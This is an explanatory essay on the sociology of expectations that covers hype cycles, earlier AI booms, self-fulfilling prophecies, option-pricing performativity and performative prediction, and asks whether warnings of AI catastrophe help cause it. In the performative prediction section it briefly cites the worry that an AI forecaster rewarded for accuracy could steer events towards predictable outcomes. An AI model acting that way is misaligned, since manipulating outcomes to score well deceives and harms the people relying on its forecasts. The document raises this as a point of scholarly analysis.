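# The sociology of expectations and the effects of predicting AI catastrophe

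## What does the sociology of expectations study?

The sociology of expectations is a branch of science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. An expectation here is a public statement, hopeful or fearful, about a technology's future that others can act on. A company's promise of a cure is an expectation, and so is a scientist's warning of an accident. Sociologists in this field study who changes their plans in response to such statements, who spends money, what engineers build and what governments forbid.

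Most case studies in the sociology of expectations come from medicine, materials and electronics. Artificial intelligence raises the same questions but is an unusual case, because many of the best-known statements about its future are warnings. A catastrophe claim is a public statement that advanced AI may kill, disempower or permanently harm humanity. AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have made such claims, and some critics reply that the claims help bring about the harm they describe. This reply often fails to distinguish two kinds of effect. An intermediate outcome is a step towards the predicted harm, such as more money, faster development or a race between rivals. The final outcome is the harm itself, such as loss of human control over AI. Even if a warning draws investors into AI, critics would still have to show that the investors' money made the catastrophe more likely.

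### Looking at the future

In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed studying how people use forecasts in the present to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty". This differs from forecasting itself, which estimates when a technology will arrive and how well it will work, and can later be checked against what happened.

The most obvious of these uses is raising money, since a young biotechnology firm with nothing to sell can offer investors only an account of what it will sell one day. Expectations also help people coordinate. When the American politician Al Gore called the internet an information superhighway, he gave people a common picture to plan around. The sociologist Sally Wyatt, whose work Brown and Michael discuss, argued that such metaphors affect how a technology ends up organised. Expectations can also help people make decisions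 under uncertainty. A funder who cannot know which of five approaches will work may treat a widely shared forecast as reason enough to pick one.

An analyst who works this way can trace the effects of a forecast without first deciding whether it is true, since false forecasts have raised large sums of money and accurate ones have been ignored. Sociologists use "performativity" to mean the capacity of a description, model or prediction to change what it describes. The self-fulfilling prophecy is its most famous form. But the approach does not imply that talk alone determines what happens, and Brown and Michael insist on keeping pictures of the future separate from later events. Many confident promises have failed because cells and materials did not behave as planned, or because the public was unimpressed.

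Before 1990 few scholars treated expectations as a subject in their own right. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, links the later interest in them to research funding. From the 1980s governments in the richer countries offered new money for "strategic" and "priority" research, and laboratories had to compete for it, which gave them a reason to advertise. The sociologist Ulrike Felt documented this in a 1993 study, summarised by Audétat, that compared press coverage of high-temperature superconductors in four countries. These materials carry electric current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors, and an IBM laboratory in Zurich had made an important discovery about them in 1986. Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers kept largely to the technical details, while American newspapers wrote about technological dreams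 and the contest with Japan.

The physics was the same in all four countries. Felt attributed the difference to money. American universities knew they needed public support to keep their public funding, and this part of physics was under severe financial pressure. One discovery in four countries is a small sample, but it counts against the idea that a breakthrough generates its own excitement, and against the common view that journalists exaggerate while scientists stay sober.

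The field's usual starting point is Harro van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). In it, he argued that promises play a role in every phase of innovation and that social studies of technology had somewhat neglected them. His supervisor was Arie Rip, one of the first European researchers in the area to pay attention to funding agencies. Van Lente studied expectations at three scales: one research project at the Dutch chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television.

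Other scholars soon took up the subject. *Contested Futures*, a volume edited by Nik Brown, Brian Rappert and Andrew Webster in 2000, brought together contributors who examined how other people's predictions worked instead of making their own. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers, formed two years later. Its *About the network* lists among its interests how expectations differ between policy makers, research scientists and consumers. Brown and Michael's article appeared in 2003. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) was the editorial for a double issue of the same journal. By then the field had a name and a recognisable group of authors. It has since spread into business schools. Pollock and Williams, in *After Hype* (2026), argue that companies now organise and calculate hype as a routine part of the digital economy. Galanos,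 Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, also treat hype as a central force in technology rather than a side effect.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente's central claim is that people turn promises into requirements. Over a few years, something a laboratory might do becomes something it has to do, though nobody has ordered it. Researchers call this the promise-requirement cycle. The standard case is membrane technology, which Van Lente discussed in the thesis and again with Rip in 1998.

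A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers in different industries use membranes to take salt out of seawater, clean the blood of kidney patients and separate gases. Van Lente asked how a single field called membrane technology came to exist, with its own specialists and budgets. He described its rise as a social world emerging around the promise of a possible future technology.

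The cycle begins when somebody makes a promise. Suppose a group of chemists announces that membranes could replace much of the boiling and distilling that industry now does, and use less energy. It helps that the claim is still general, because nobody can refute it yet, and a water company and a dairy can both see a use for it.

Once the promise is public, others must take a position on it. A firm that makes distillation equipment can invest in membranes, argue against them or wait, but even waiting is now a decision that its managers may have to defend, especially if a competitor invests. A firm that doubts the promise may still start a small membrane project purely as insurance, and outsiders will count that project as another sign that the field is serious.

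As more organisations take positions, a shared agenda forms. People who disagree about how successful membranes will be can still agree on the obstacles: membranes clog, wear out, let the wrong molecules through and cost too much. The broad promise has become a list of problems, each small enough for a laboratory to work on.

Funders and researchers then fill in the agenda. A ministry opens a programme with the listed problems as its headings, and scientists write proposals to fit. Van Lente and Rip described such expectations as prospective structures, outlines of a future arrangement that people complete by acting on them. The promise now becomes a requirement, because the scientists who took the money owe results and the ministry has to show that the programme was worthwhile. When results come in, advocates raise, trim or drop their claims, and the cycle starts again. According to Audétat,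 the results may fall far short of the original promise if they are convincing enough to win another round of funding.

Expectations also protect work that would otherwise look like a failure. In the AKZO case, van Lente found that they both shaped the research agenda and protected the project. A manager might cancel an early prototype because of its present performance, but will tolerate a few bad years if they see it as a step towards something large.

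The model explains well how obligations arise, but it has known exceptions and doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will enforce those obligations. Audétat points to promises that brought results but still lost their backing after a round or two, because venture capitalists found them unattractive or because they threatened established interests. Other technologies missed their promised breakthroughs but kept their credibility and funding, as though their advocates could postpone delivery indefinitely. He explains the difference partly by popularity, meaning how much public attention a promise attracts, whether enthusiastic or worried.

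A case study of this kind can trace a promise from a speech to an agenda to a budget, but it cannot show what would have happened without the speech. This limit matters for every later claim about AI. Engineers had sound technical reasons to work on membranes, and some would have done so whatever anyone promised. The case makes the mechanism credible, but how much of the field's growth it explains remains uncertain.

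### Hype, disappointment and distance from the laboratory

Brown and Michael studied a technology that had already disappointed early hopes. Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into human patients. Its main obstacle is that the human immune system attacks foreign tissue. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer suggested a solution, which was to breed pigs whose organs carried human genetic markers. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as though everybody would receive a pig heart at fifty.

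Brown and Michael drew on documents from the previous two decades, focus groups with members of the public, and interviews with scientists, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives. They asked interviewees to recall what they had once expected, and then to say what they thought of newer fields such as stem cell research.

The interviewees remembered that nearly everyone had believed hyperacute rejection, the violent reaction that destroys a foreign organ very soon after surgery, was the one serious barrier. Scientists found ways to deal with it, but then met further immune barriers. A regulator recalled that the committee overseeing the field included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because at the time everyone was thinking about whole organs and hardly anyone about putting animal cells into the brain. The expectation that determined the committee's membership had faded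 by the time of the interviews.

The agreement did not extend to stem cells. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation thought the new field would move quite quickly because, he reasoned, putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology and growing human cells does not. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish laboratory known for cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles and said that people who need money are under pressure to hype. Both men remembered the disappointment of xenotransplantation, but only the researcher drew a general lesson from it.

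To explain this, Brown and Michael borrowed the certainty trough from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had developed it in a study of nuclear missile guidance. Picture a graph with distance from the research along the bottom and uncertainty up the side. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the experiments, because they see the failed runs and the judgement calls. It drops among those who use the results without producing them, such as managers, officials and hopeful patients, who tend to receive the conclusion with the doubts removed. It rises again among people committed to a rival technology or opposed to the whole enterprise. (Opponents are not always doubters: criti-hype is Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that takes a technology's inflated claims at face value and so spreads them.)

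One objection is that scientists are often the loudest promoters of their own work. Brown and Michael answer that such a scientist has two roles. As a researcher she knows how shaky the results are, but as an entrepreneur she uses them to attract investors, so she may sound cautious in the lab and certain in public. Founders can profit early from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses if the product never arrives.

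This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper describes its material as a small snapshot, and the contrast over stem cells rests on a few quoted interviews. Still, the account gives readers reason not to mistake confidence for knowledge, and to ask which role any speaker is playing and to which audience.

Disappointment with a promising technology often comes suddenly. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) explains why, drawing on van Lente. As problems accumulate, advocates cannot quietly lower their claims, because their allies and funders might leave. Instead they make stronger reassurances, and the gap between what they say and what they know grows until they cannot sustain it. This happened in British xenotransplantation, where the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the firm Imutran almost overnight, just as leaks revealed that negative findings from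 animal studies had been concealed. Brown also describes the harm to people who had believed the promises. Many Icelanders bought shares in deCODE, a company set up to exploit the nation's genetic records, after their government had promoted it, and the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

None of this proved that xenotransplantation was impossible. In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland put a genetically modified pig heart into a living patient, who survived for about two months, and other teams have since transplanted pig kidneys. The promoters of the 1990s were badly wrong about how soon it would happen, and that error could easily have made their critics too sure that it never would.

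### Does the hype curve fit real technologies?

The best-known picture of rising and falling expectations is the hype cycle chart, which the American consultancy Gartner has published since the 1990s. After a triggering event, the curve climbs steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary use. Each year Gartner's analysts mark where they think current technologies stand, and companies consult the chart when deciding what to buy. In a looser sense, a hype cycle is any rise in expectations around a technology followed by disappointment and sometimes recovery.

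Sociologists were unsure from early on whether the pattern was general. The programme of a workshop in Utrecht, the Expectations Network's *Expectations in Science & Technology* (2003), included a session on that question. Brown and Michael had found that the usual reasoning was circular. People judge that a technology is young because hopes for it are high, and they expect hopes to be high because the technology is young. Anyone who places a technology on the curve in this way assumes the pattern the curve is meant to demonstrate.

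*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined three cases: telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. It found that the hype cycles varied a lot in shape, and concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. If investors lose faith in one gene therapy trial, for example, researchers can regroup as long as investors still believe in genetic medicine as a whole.

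In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) tested Gartner's chart by searching the company's own technology databases for hype cycles, and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that analysts still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within existing models of how technologies mature, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

*Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino, 2016) traces expectations about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, through science, policy and markets. It describes a wave of expectations that moves through places as well as time. If that is right, enthusiasm can be rising among officials when it is no longer new among physicists, so one point on a single curve can't describe the state of the technology.

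Expectations about new technologies often overshoot and then fall, but the comparative evidence does not support a standard shape or timetable, and recovery is not assured. A surge of excitement about AI therefore does not show that a collapse is due, and a collapse would be little evidence of what the technology can eventually do. Audétat also points out that Gartner takes part in the market for promises that it claims to describe. A manager who sees a technology near the trough on Gartner's chart may put off buying it, and so deepen the trough.

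### Earlier booms in artificial intelligence

AI had been through two such rises and falls before 1990. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few dozen Russian sentences into English, and one of the organisers suggested that solving the general problem might take only three to five years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. American military agencies paid for much of the research.

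Government reviewers ended that boom. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and federal support for it shrank. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had not come near its larger aims, and Britain limited its support to a handful of universities. American military funders also increasingly demanded results with a definite use during the 1970s.

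The second boom grew out of expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from specialists. One of them, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, checked customers' computer orders and reportedly saved the firm tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. Britain and the United States announced large programmes of their own the following year. Van Lente's account fits this episode well, because one government had made a promise and others found they had to take a position on it, whether or not they thought it would succeed.

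Some of the earliest doubts came from inside the field. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, researchers who had lived through the 1970s, including Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, warned that businesses were more enthusiastic than the technology justified and that an "AI winter" would follow. Sales of the specialised computers that ran much of the software collapsed in 1987, after cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up. The American military cut its spending soon afterwards, and the Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without meeting its main goals.

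Official reviews caused one of the two declines, and a failing hardware market caused the other. The recovery also differs from Gartner's picture, because expectations for expert systems never returned to their 1984 level. Interest returned through machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Researchers had worked on that approach since the 1950s, but had trouble getting funding for long stretches.

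## When does a prediction bring about what it predicts, and when does it prevent it?

A prediction is self-fulfilling only if people act on it and their actions produce the event it describes. Japan's Fifth Generation plan changed what other governments did, but it was not self-fulfilling because it did not come true.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is solvent in 1932, but one Wednesday a rumour that it is about to fail brings an unusual number of depositors to the counters. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the queue gives other depositors a reason to worry, and more people join it. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Merton pointed out that this cannot happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect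 on its orbit.

People often forget that, in Merton's definition, the prophecy must begin as "a false definition of the situation", which then leads to behaviour that makes it true. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been true from the start and so not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Because the behaviour makes the prophecy true, the original error is hard to spot afterwards, and whoever started the rumour can point to the bank's closure as proof of having been right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error".

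Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that black workers broke strikes. Many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, then took the work that employers offered during strikes. Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted black workers, which gave Merton some evidence that the exclusion came first. He mentioned the opposite process, in which a prediction prompts actions that stop it from coming true, only in a footnote. He called this the "suicidal prophecy", and it is also known as the self-defeating prophecy.

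Merton's condition that the expectation be false at first is sometimes difficult to apply. If police expect a crowd to be violent and charge it, and the crowd fights back, there may be no fact about how violent the crowd "really" was before the charge. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, and speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". He adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is going on. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so he does not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

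Biggs also reviewed the evidence that such prophecies occur. In some experiments, psychologists picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these children had special potential. Under the most favourable conditions, about 63 percent of the chosen pupils later scored above the median of the others, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Outside experiments, though, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate, so there are fewer false ones that could become self-fulfilling.

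The evidence on banks supports Merton less. Runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals during the panic of 1893, but Biggs found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had already been in worse condition than the ones that survived. Large depositors tended to know which banks were sound and to leave their money in them.

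False beliefs can also fade. In an online experiment that Biggs describes, researchers reversed a popularity chart so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. Listeners began to download those songs more, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up the chart.

### How a formula changed prices

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In a 1956 BBC talk, he observed that some sentences do something rather than describe something, as when a person says "I do" at a wedding. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, credit the French sociologist Michel Callon with applying the idea to economics, where traders and regulators may change a market by using a model of it.

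Donald MacKenzie sorts these effects by strength (summarised in New England Diary). Performativity is generic when people in a market use an economic idea at all, and effective when their use of it makes a difference. It is Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using an economic model makes the market more like the model. Counterperformativity occurs when using the model makes the market less like it. Of these, Barnesian performativity is closest to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, though only Merton's definition requires a false belief.

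The best-studied case is option pricing. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a given date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, gave the theory another derivation. For a share that pays no dividends, the formula is:

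C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−iT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (i + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the option, S is the current share price, K is the strike, T is the time left in years and i is the riskless rate of interest. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The share's volatility, σ, is how much its price moves around in a year. Traders can look up the other inputs but have to estimate σ.

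If a share trades at $100, its volatility is 20 percent and the interest rate is zero, a one-year option with a strike price of $100 should cost about $7.97. Traders can also run the formula backwards. If the option sells for $9, the formula gives a volatility of about 22.6 percent, which traders call the implied volatility. A share has only one volatility over a given period, so all the options on it that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility. Checking whether they did became the main test of the formula.

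*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that the formula only approximately fitted prices in the small New York options market, and initially fitted even less well on the new Chicago exchange, which opened in 1973. Black then began selling sheets of theoretical prices. Traders in Chicago used them to find two options on the same share, one too expensive by the formula and one too cheap, and sold the first while buying the second. This pushed the high price down and the low price up, which brought the implied volatilities closer together. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining differences were too small to matter economically.

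The formula's assumptions also became more realistic. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing and that investors can borrow freely at the riskless rate, neither of which was close to true in 1973. Costs fell over the following years, partly because of better technology and partly because the theory gave options a respectable purpose and made regulators less inclined to see them as gambling. Regulators also let the exchange's professional dealers borrow the full cost of their shareholdings, as long as those holdings stayed close to the amounts calculated with the formula. Using the formula therefore gave dealers the freedom to borrow that it assumed they had.

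MacKenzie uses the 1987 crash to answer the objection that the formula was correct from the start and traders simply took a few years to learn it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he reports that on 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent and S&P 500 futures fell 29 percent. If share prices moved as the formula assumes, the probability of such a fall in the futures would have been about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since the crash, traders have charged extra for options that pay out in a crash, so implied volatility varies with the strike price and the formula fits less well. It is hard to see why traders would have moved away from the formula's prices if they had merely been learning the right ones.

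This shows that the close fit was temporary, but not how much of it the formula had caused. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, by MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, attributes the formula's success to its use in trading and to changes in the market that made its assumptions more accurate. Mixon (2009) gives the formula a smaller role. He argues that option traders were already doing something similar, that the formula refined their methods, and that the opening of organised exchanges directly caused the boom in trading.

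The crash is also MacKenzie and Bamford's main example of counterperformativity. In the 1980s many investment funds bought portfolio insurance, which used option theory to limit their losses by selling as prices fell. One fund can do this without disturbing the market, and the theory assumes that everyone can. But when many funds sell together, they push prices down further, which requires them to sell more. Economists still disagree about how much of the 1987 fall this explains. But option theory, which had helped make prices more regular in the 1970s, could make them less regular once enough money was invested using it.

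The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects to calling any of this performative. Saying "I do" is part of getting married, whereas a published formula affects prices only if somebody trades on it. His objection is about vocabulary, but it also matters in practice, because an effect that depends on other people's decisions has several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

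### Can a public forecast be correct if people react to it?

If a forecaster publicly puts the chance of some event at 10 percent, people's reactions may raise it to 12 percent. When she corrects the forecast, people react again, and it is not obvious that she can ever publish a figure that stays accurate after people react to it.

Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Simon was thinking about election polls, which may draw some voters towards the leader and others towards the underdog. Both papers assume that people react continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

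Let q be the announced probability of an event, and let F(q) be its actual probability once people have reacted. A forecast is correct, or self-consistent, if F(q) = q. If F is continuous, at least one such forecast exists. The difference F(q) − q cannot be negative when q is 0, because no probability is below 0, and it likewise cannot be positive when q is 1. It must therefore be zero for some q from 0 to 1. The proof for forecasts of several quantities at once uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

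The proof doesn't show where that point is. To find it, the forecaster would have to know how people react to the forecast, which is often harder than predicting the event. There may also be several such points, and some may be disasters.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same problem in machine learning. One of their examples is a bank whose model rates a borrower as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes the borrower more likely to default. Let θ stand for the settings of the model, D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error, or loss, on a case Z. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if:

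θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

After the bank has used the model and borrowers have responded, no other settings would fit the new data better, so retraining would produce the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the world reacts, as the most the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss: γ is large when the loss rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever that number is below 1. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee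 of convergence also disappears if the loss lacks either of the two required properties.

A stable forecast can score worse than an inaccurate one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 is then exactly right, but a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower expected squared error. The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, which is then about 0.77, but it also makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs the inaccuracy.

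Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, worries about the same incentive in AI systems that people consult for forecasts, because a system rewarded for accuracy could gain by steering events towards predictable outcomes. Stable models can also perform badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the only stable model has the highest expected loss of any model.

### A toy example

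The following example applies this reasoning to a catastrophe claim. It is a toy, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a widely trusted forecaster announces that the probability of an AI catastrophe is q. The actual probability then becomes:

p = a + (r − s)q

Here a is the risk if the forecaster announces no danger at all. The announcement has two effects, both proportional to q. It adds risk by acceleration, at rate r, perhaps because rivals decide that such a powerful technology is worth getting first. It also removes risk by precaution, at rate s. Setting p equal to q gives the self-consistent forecast:

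q = a / (1 − r + s)

Let a = 0.10, r = 0.5 and s = 0.3. The self-consistent forecast is 0.10/0.8, or 0.125. If the forecaster first announces 0.10, the risk becomes 0.12. When she announces 0.12, it becomes 0.124, and after a few more corrections her forecast is very close to 0.125. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is |r − s|, or 0.2, so the condition for convergence holds easily.

If the two rates are swapped, so that r = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the self-consistent forecast drops to 0.10/1.2, or about 0.083, and the warning makes the world slightly safer. The warning still causes some acceleration. An investigator could find emails proving that real companies sped up because of it, but would be wrong to conclude that the warning had increased the danger, because the net effect depends on r − s, not on r alone.

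Even in the harmful version, most of the final risk, 0.10 of the 0.125, existed before the forecast. If the forecaster exaggerates and announces 0.50, the risk rises to 0.20, which is twice the original level but still far below the forecast. So a warning can do harm without coming close to fulfilling itself. With the rates swapped, the same exaggeration reduces the risk to zero, and the forecaster will probably look foolish.

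All of this assumes that people respond in proportion to the announced risk, and often they don't. Suppose instead that governments and companies ignore any announced risk below 0.20, but panic and race each other at 0.20 or above. The actual risk is 0.05 if they don't race and 0.40 if they do. Two forecasts are then self-consistent, because announcing 0.05 leaves the risk at 0.05, while announcing 0.40 starts a race that raises it to 0.40. Two forecasters with identical evidence could choose different numbers, and each would be right if governments and companies listened to her.

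A bank run has this structure. The bank survives if depositors expect it to, because they leave their money in, and it fails if they expect it to fail, because they withdraw it. Biggs explains that the switch can be so sudden because a depositor loses very little by withdrawing but could lose everything by waiting, so it is reasonable to withdraw on a fairly weak suspicion. Each withdrawal then strengthens the suspicions of the people who are still waiting.

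The jump can also go the other way. Suppose people relax when the announced risk is below 0.20, leaving the actual risk at 0.40, and take precautions when it is 0.20 or above, cutting the actual risk to 0.05. No forecast is then self-consistent, because announcing 0.40 leads to precautions that make the forecast too high, and announcing 0.05 leads to neglect that makes it too low. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining swings back and forth forever. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common wherever people act once a prediction crosses a threshold. The continuity that the 1954 proofs require is therefore a serious restriction.

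Nobody has measured how warnings about AI affect the risk from it. Critics who say that catastrophe claims are self-fulfilling may be thinking of something like a bank run, where predicting a collapse can help cause it, but the theory is equally compatible with warnings that slightly raise or slightly lower the risk.

### What would show that a catastrophe claim fulfils itself?

Merton's own condition is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how large the danger was before people began to talk about it. A more practical question is whether the talk has made catastrophe more likely. Anyone who says it has needs to show four things, which overlap with Biggs's checklist for self-fulfilling prophecies. Another of Merton's examples illustrates them. Two governments become convinced that war between them is inevitable, each builds up its weapons in self-defence, each sees the other's weapons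 as a threat, and eventually they fight.

First, an audience must have acted because it believed the claim. Ministers must have bought weapons because they believed the prediction of war, not merely have heard or quoted it. Biggs questions this step in Merton's argument that white Americans underfunded black schools because they thought black children less able. The belief may have been an excuse for existing hostility, in which case correcting it would have changed nothing. Similarly, an executive who mentions the dangers of AI while expanding a laboratory may have had other reasons to expand it.

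Second, the action must have produced an intermediate outcome, such as larger arsenals or, for AI, more money or faster development. The promise-requirement cycle is one way this can happen. But plans often fail, and a new fund or law may have little effect on how fast anyone develops AI.

Third, the intermediate outcome must have raised the chance of the final one. Larger arsenals can lead to war or deter it. Money that goes into AI because of a warning may fund more powerful systems, research on controlling them, or both, and the net effect is the r − s of the toy example. This step is the hardest to establish because the final outcome has not occurred and researchers have no past cases to compare.

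Fourth, the predicted outcome must be one that would not have happened anyway. Most of the Chicago banks that failed in 1932 were probably failing before depositors ran on them, even though the runs would have looked like the cause. With AI, the equivalent question is how much of the investment and the speed of development would have come from cheaper computing and the prospect of profit if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

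## Can a frightening forecast do the work of a promise?

Van Lente's membrane enthusiasts promised cheaper and cleaner ways to separate chemicals, which people wanted. A catastrophe claim may also start a promise-requirement cycle, even though almost nobody wants what it describes, because it shares some assumptions with hopeful claims. Suppose one speaker says that AI will cure most diseases within twenty years, and another says that it may kill everyone within twenty years. A listener who believes either of them has to accept that AI will be extremely powerful, that it is coming fairly soon and that somebody ought to act. Because of this overlap, many scholars of expectations treat fear and hope as alike in structure. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) discusses alarm about AI and utopian hopes for it as a single kind of speculation. Terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which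 usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, are vague enough to support both.

Optimists ask for money and patience, while pessimists usually ask for restraint, safety research or new laws. A warning can have the same effect as a promise only if its audience believes the claim about AI's power and ignores the advice. Some audiences may do that, but the structure of the forecast doesn't guarantee it.

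Fear plainly promotes a technology when the danger lies in going without it. According to the People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, supporters of biotechnology describe futures in which more and more people will starve, suffer and die unless the research goes ahead. People frightened by such futures have a reason to pay for the technology. In a catastrophe claim, the technology itself is the danger, and it is much less obvious who benefits from making the claim.

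### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was describing critics who accept a company's claims about how much its product will change the world and disagree only about whether the change is good.

Vinsel took some of his main examples from social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff describes companies that use personal data to predict and steer what people do, and the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* (2020) describes them in much the same way. Vinsel thought both had accepted the industry's boasts about itself, despite weak evidence that targeted advertising works so well. An advertiser who watches the film might reasonably spend more on Facebook. According to Belshaw's *Criti-hype,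 a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, the writer Cory Doctorow calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors.

According to Horning's *The postman always rings twice*, Vinsel argues that academics help with the pitch because research funders pay for studies of the social implications of emerging technologies, which leads scholars to attach themselves to whatever is emerging. The sums can be large. The Human Genome Project set aside between 3 and 5 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. Horning traces the habit back much further than research grants, to Plato's condemnation of writing. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay, from 2024, in which Vinsel complains that scholars who publicly deplore technology's harms often choose to study products that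 few people use yet.

Vinsel also discussed AI in an episode of a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. The episode applied the term criti-hype to predictions that a future system will fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips, and suggested that the people who make them are selling something.

Vinsel argues that critics overrate the technology and that overrating it helps the seller. Either claim could be true without the other. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica fits the first claim but not the second. In 2018 newspapers reported that it had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and many commentators said it could swing elections, much as its own salesmen did. Britain's data regulator later concluded that its methods were mostly ordinary. By then, critics who repeated the firm's hype had helped drive away its clients,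 and it had closed as a result.

The claim about accuracy has a different problem, because anyone who calls a warning criti-hype assumes that the technology is weaker than its makers say. That assumption was reasonable for social media advertising, but it is riskier for AI, since many sceptical estimates from 2021 of language models' future abilities were far too low.

### When "if" turns into "then"

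The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann had made a related objection fourteen years earlier in *If and Then* (2007). His target was the ethics of human enhancement, which was attracting a lot of interest at the time because of nanotechnology. He noticed a kind of sentence that begins with a possibility and ends with a demand: if machines could one day read thoughts, then we need laws to protect the privacy of our brains. The first half is a guess, but by the second half the speaker is treating it as settled.

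His clearest example concerns ageing. If doctors could abolish ageing, people would indeed have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts shortened this to the claim that anyone who questions the research now is complicit in murder. The shortened claim leaves out the doubt about whether the research can succeed and gives the listener a duty to support it. This is close to the step in van Lente's cycle where a promise becomes a requirement.

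Nordmann accepted that imaginary cases can be useful. Philosophers have learned a lot from Descartes's evil demon, he pointed out, without believing in it. But he worried that ethical attention is scarce and that people were focusing on the wrong things. While ethicists debated thought-controlled machines, surgeons were already using deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter a patient's movements and sometimes mood. He thought the response to climate change was a better model. Governments and the public first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real, and then looked for ways to slow it, without having to assume any breakthrough in basic science.

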